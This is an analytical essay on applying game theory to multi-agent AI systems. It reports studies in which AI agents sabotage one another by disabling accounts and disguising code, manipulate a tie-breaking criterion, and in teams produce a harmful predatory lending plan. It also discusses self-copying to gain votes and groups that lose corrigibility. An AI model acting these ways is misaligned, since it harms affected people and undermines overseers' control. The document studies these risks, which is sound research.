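Games and aggregation rules are defined for a fixed list of players or voters. People join and leave committees, but rarely in the middle of a vote, so this assumption usually holds for them. Software can start, stop or copy an AI agent during a task, and the copy can include everything the original has read. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that an agent "can be forked or repurposed at will", so the conditions that make human coordination work may not hold.

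Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo decide by majority vote, and Cleo is an AI agent that can start copies of itself. If it starts two copies that vote as it does, Cleo controls three of the five votes and always wins. The anonymity condition gives every ballot the same weight, which is fair among three people but rewards anyone who can produce more voters.

One fix is to count the people the agents work for instead of the agents. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood pair each person (the principal) with exactly one agent. If Cleo's principal has one vote however many copies Cleo starts, Cleo gains no votes by copying itself. This helps when agents represent different people, but not when all the agents work for one user.

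Another repair is to treat roles, rather than agents, as the group's members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team by its models, the links along which they can send messages, and the prompt that gives each agent its role. In one of its examples, a clinic has a manager and two agents that summarise patients' feedback, one for surnames from A to H and one for I to Z. If a new agent takes over the second summariser's prompt, the roles stay the same. But the new agent hasn't read the old one's feedback, so the team may have lost information that only the old agent had.

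This description also keeps the number of agents fixed. A modeller could list every agent that might ever start and mark most of them as absent, but even 20 possible agents give more than a million combinations of present and absent agents.

### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model differ only because of their instructions, their tools, what they have read, and chance, so they can be surprisingly alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards.

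In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. For copies of a model, it is unclear what changing alone means, because new instructions can change one agent but retraining changes all of them. As described earlier, program equilibrium extends the analysis to agents that can read each other's code, and subjective embedded equilibrium extends it to agents that treat their own choices as evidence about a copy's. Both concepts allow copies to cooperate, but they also allow mutual defection. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that their causal test may also need a different notion of rationality for copies, but leave the details to future work.

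Sharing weights doesn't make copies a single player, either. In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of one Claude model had four hours on a shared machine to convert the same Python program, each to a different language. None knew at first that the others existed.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never ended. Some of the Mythos 5 truces came after one agent had locked the others out and later reversed this.

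The test made conflict likely, because no agent could finish its job without undoing another's. It is still strong evidence that copies of a model don't automatically act as one. Their three sets of instructions easily explain why they shut down each other's programs, whereas a modeller who treated the model as the only player would need a single goal that explained it. The 18 identical names are the opposite case, because a modeller could predict them from the model's habits without knowing much about any particular agent. Whether to treat the model or each agent as the player therefore depends on whether the modeller wants to predict what copies do alike, which the shared model explains, or what they do differently, much of which comes from their instructions and messages.

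### Preferences that change during the work

Game theory usually takes each player's utilities as given. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a tournament to find out which language ran the program best. Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up the conversions their users had assigned. An agent that cared only about completing its own conversion would have had little reason to accept the result while it could still fight.

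The agents' goals may have stayed the same, though. They may have wanted to be useful all along and realised that the fight was helping nobody. The Rust agent kept pursuing its instructions. Its written reasoning shows that it looked for a criterion that would seem neutral but on which Rust would probably win.

Messages might also change whether an agent thinks of itself as part of a group. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests, as a conjecture, that an agent could pick up this identity from its peers and then write messages that pass it on. Training could make this more likely. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown said that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from peers disrupted their reasoning. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*,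 reports OpenAI's view that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent helped make them defer to other agents.

Team reasoning is a natural extension, because a member who identifies with a group takes on the group's goal. In Bacharach's version, messages that made each player in the camera game more than 50 per cent likely to identify with the pair would change the team's best rule from defecting to cooperating. But the theory takes that probability as given, so predicting an AI team's behaviour would also require knowing how much each message changes the probability.

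A modeller could instead let an agent's preferences depend on everything it has read. That covers every case, but unless the model limits how reading changes preferences, it can fit any behaviour after the fact and so predicts nothing.

### Well-behaved members, badly behaved teams

Shen and colleagues (at Anthropic, the Constellation Institute and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers) tested whether a model behaves as well in a team as it does alone. They built 12 simulated tasks in which the most profitable answer was also harmful. In ten, a consultancy had to write a business plan for a scenario based on a real case brought by a US federal agency. The other two were software projects. One team had to recommend news articles that would get many views, although false ones tended to get more, and the other had to decide cheaply which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

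Each result got a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. For the consultancy, the ethics score measured how well the result followed principles adapted from the published constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. For the software, it measured how well the result avoided recommending misinformation or missing cases of sepsis.

In one consultancy task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent. Its most profitable customers included poorer households and members of some minority communities, who often extended their loans or paid late fees. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target them and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances instead. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes, offering them automatic refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators. In a summary of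 the study, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

Dividing the work helped produce this result. Agents that only had to search the web or project revenues did so without considering the whole plan, and their instructions didn't include the ethical limits. Agents with broader roles raised objections, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. The agent that wrote the final proposal therefore heard mostly from agents that had gone along with the plan. Some agents with concerns also added caveats where a lone agent would have refused, which is why the bank's plan included compliance paperwork.

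The software teams had a similar problem. Lone agents working on the news task usually combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for all-caps headlines, while teams usually relied on the language model alone. In one run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without mentioning the conflict.

Shen and colleagues checked whether lone agents scored better on ethics only because they refused more often. Removing the refusals reduced the gap between lone agents and teams in the consultancy tasks from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, so most of it remained. Blinded human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for the lone agents' proposals. Among 90 consultancy teams of different sizes, structure made little difference.

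A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, made much more difference. The table shows the team's ethics score minus the single agent's:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

In the news task, the newer model improved single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap between them didn't change. The GPT models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. The study doesn't show that teams always behave worse, but it does show that a good result for a single agent is not enough to conclude that a team of the same agents will behave well. Better training of the model may or may not fix the problem.

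A group can also lack other good properties that its members have. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents who are each corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down, can form a group that isn't. A group can also make worse decisions than a single agent with the same facts. In a test by Anthropic, a single agent with all the facts needed for a decision was nearly always right. When the facts were divided among four agents, groups running Mythos 5 chose the best option about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time.

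### Loyal agents and bad results

Sourbut and colleagues propose a way to separate an agent's loyalty to its principal from its ability to work with other agents. They measure four things on scales from 0 to 1:

- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- **Individual capability** is how close the agent comes to a best response to what the others do.
- **Collective alignment** is how closely the agents' preferences match each other.
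- **Collective capability** is how far the agents get beyond their worst equilibrium, towards the highest total welfare available.

They prove that any three of these can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value. In particular, each agent can serve its principal perfectly while the principals lose almost everything they could lose. Suppose Alice and Bob each send an agent to play this game:

| | Bob's agent cooperates | Bob's agent defects |
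|---|---|---|
| Alice's agent cooperates | 100, 100 | −1, 101 |
| Alice's agent defects | 101, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent has exactly its principal's utilities and always makes a best response, so both defect. Alice and Bob each get 0, when they would each have got 100 if both agents had cooperated. Payoffs in the game range from −1 to 101, so each loses 100 out of a range of 102, or 98 per cent. If the extra 1 that a lone defector gains and the 1 that a lone cooperator loses are made smaller, this percentage can be brought arbitrarily close to 100.

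Even if Alice's and Bob's agents are perfectly loyal and cooperate perfectly, Alice and Bob may not get the highest total welfare. The result will be Pareto-optimal for them, but the agents might give Alice's gains more weight than she and Bob would have agreed on. Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how to choose these weights.

The theory of delegation games fits the fight over programming languages quite well. Each agent followed its own instructions, the instructions conflicted, and the newest model was better at finding a settlement. The theory fits the bank's consultancy less well because it assumes that every agent has its own principal and fixed preferences, and the consultancy's agents all worked for one client. The agent that projected revenues did what its manager asked, and the theory doesn't measure what the manager left out when dividing the task.

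### Was one large group an agent?

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked independently shared their work, and some risked their own success to help the group, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). A record of their cooperation might not contain the facts needed to determine whether they formed a group agent.

The causal test would need a candidate goal for the group, a notion of rationality, and evidence of how the group responded when its circumstances changed. For example, it would help to know whether the agents would have moved together to new tasks if someone had changed which tasks earned credit. A simpler explanation is that each agent wanted to complete its own task and traded help with others. That would explain why agents shared, but not why some made sacrifices, unless those agents had little chance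 of succeeding anyway.

To run the synergy test, a researcher would have to choose an outcome in advance, such as the number of tasks solved, and record every agent's actions in a comparable form. A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 pairs and about 287 million triplets, so computing the full decomposition is infeasible. A positive result also would not identify the group's goal.

In team reasoning, an agent shares its work because "we" need it, rather than because it expects a favour in return. To apply Gold and Sugden's version, a researcher would need evidence that the agents identified with the same group, agreed on its goal and had common knowledge of both. The agents' written reasoning could provide some of this evidence, but an agent might write "we" only because its peers did. Common knowledge would be especially hard to establish among so many agents if some joined late.

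*The Hermon Moment* (2026) accepts that philosophers usually require much more of a group agent than coordination, and it doesn't claim that the July group met every condition. But it argues that an agent's original task can't fully explain what it did, because other agents had also given it jobs and made commitments that affected it. This seems right, but the same is true of a shopkeeper whose suppliers make promises, and we don't consider the shopkeeper and the suppliers one agent.

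### Many agents or one model?

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) examine how AI might progress from human level to systems more capable than large human organisations. They draw on List and Pettit's theory of group agents and consider automated corporations, with a group of copies of a single base agent as the extreme case. They expect that groups of agents could become far more capable than their members. However, they also observe that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, because the members are the same general model with different prompts, and that the gains often come from working in parallel.

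Some sceptics doubt that such a group has separate members. *Liquid intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers train models, not agents. An agent is a model with a prompt and a goal, and when it succeeds, the reward changes the model. Training may therefore give the model little reason to distinguish sharply between itself and others. When an agent reads a useful message from another, it may simply continue the work as if it had written the message itself. On this view, which the post presents as an unproven hypothesis, the July group was one fragmentary agent.

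Newport takes a more deflationary view in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, arguing that what looks like an agent reflecting on its plans is text that a language model produced because a program prompted it. This accurately describes the mechanism, but by Dennett's test it doesn't settle whether the result is an agent, just as the Martians' physics didn't settle whether the stockbroker was one.

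Some evidence suggests that the division into agents can be a matter of convenience. *Many Multi-Agent Systems Are a Workaround, Not a Destination*, by lambpetros, describes work at the University of British Columbia that converted many multi-agent systems into a single agent with a set of skills. The single agent used 53.7 per cent fewer tokens and produced results of similar quality. For those systems, a modeller would lose little by treating the group as one agent from the start.

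The bank's consultancy is harder to describe that way, because neither the model nor the team's division of work was enough on its own to predict the result. The same model refused the plan when it worked alone and produced it when it worked as a team. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 removed most of the gap between single agents and teams in the consultancy tasks, but left the gap in the news task unchanged.
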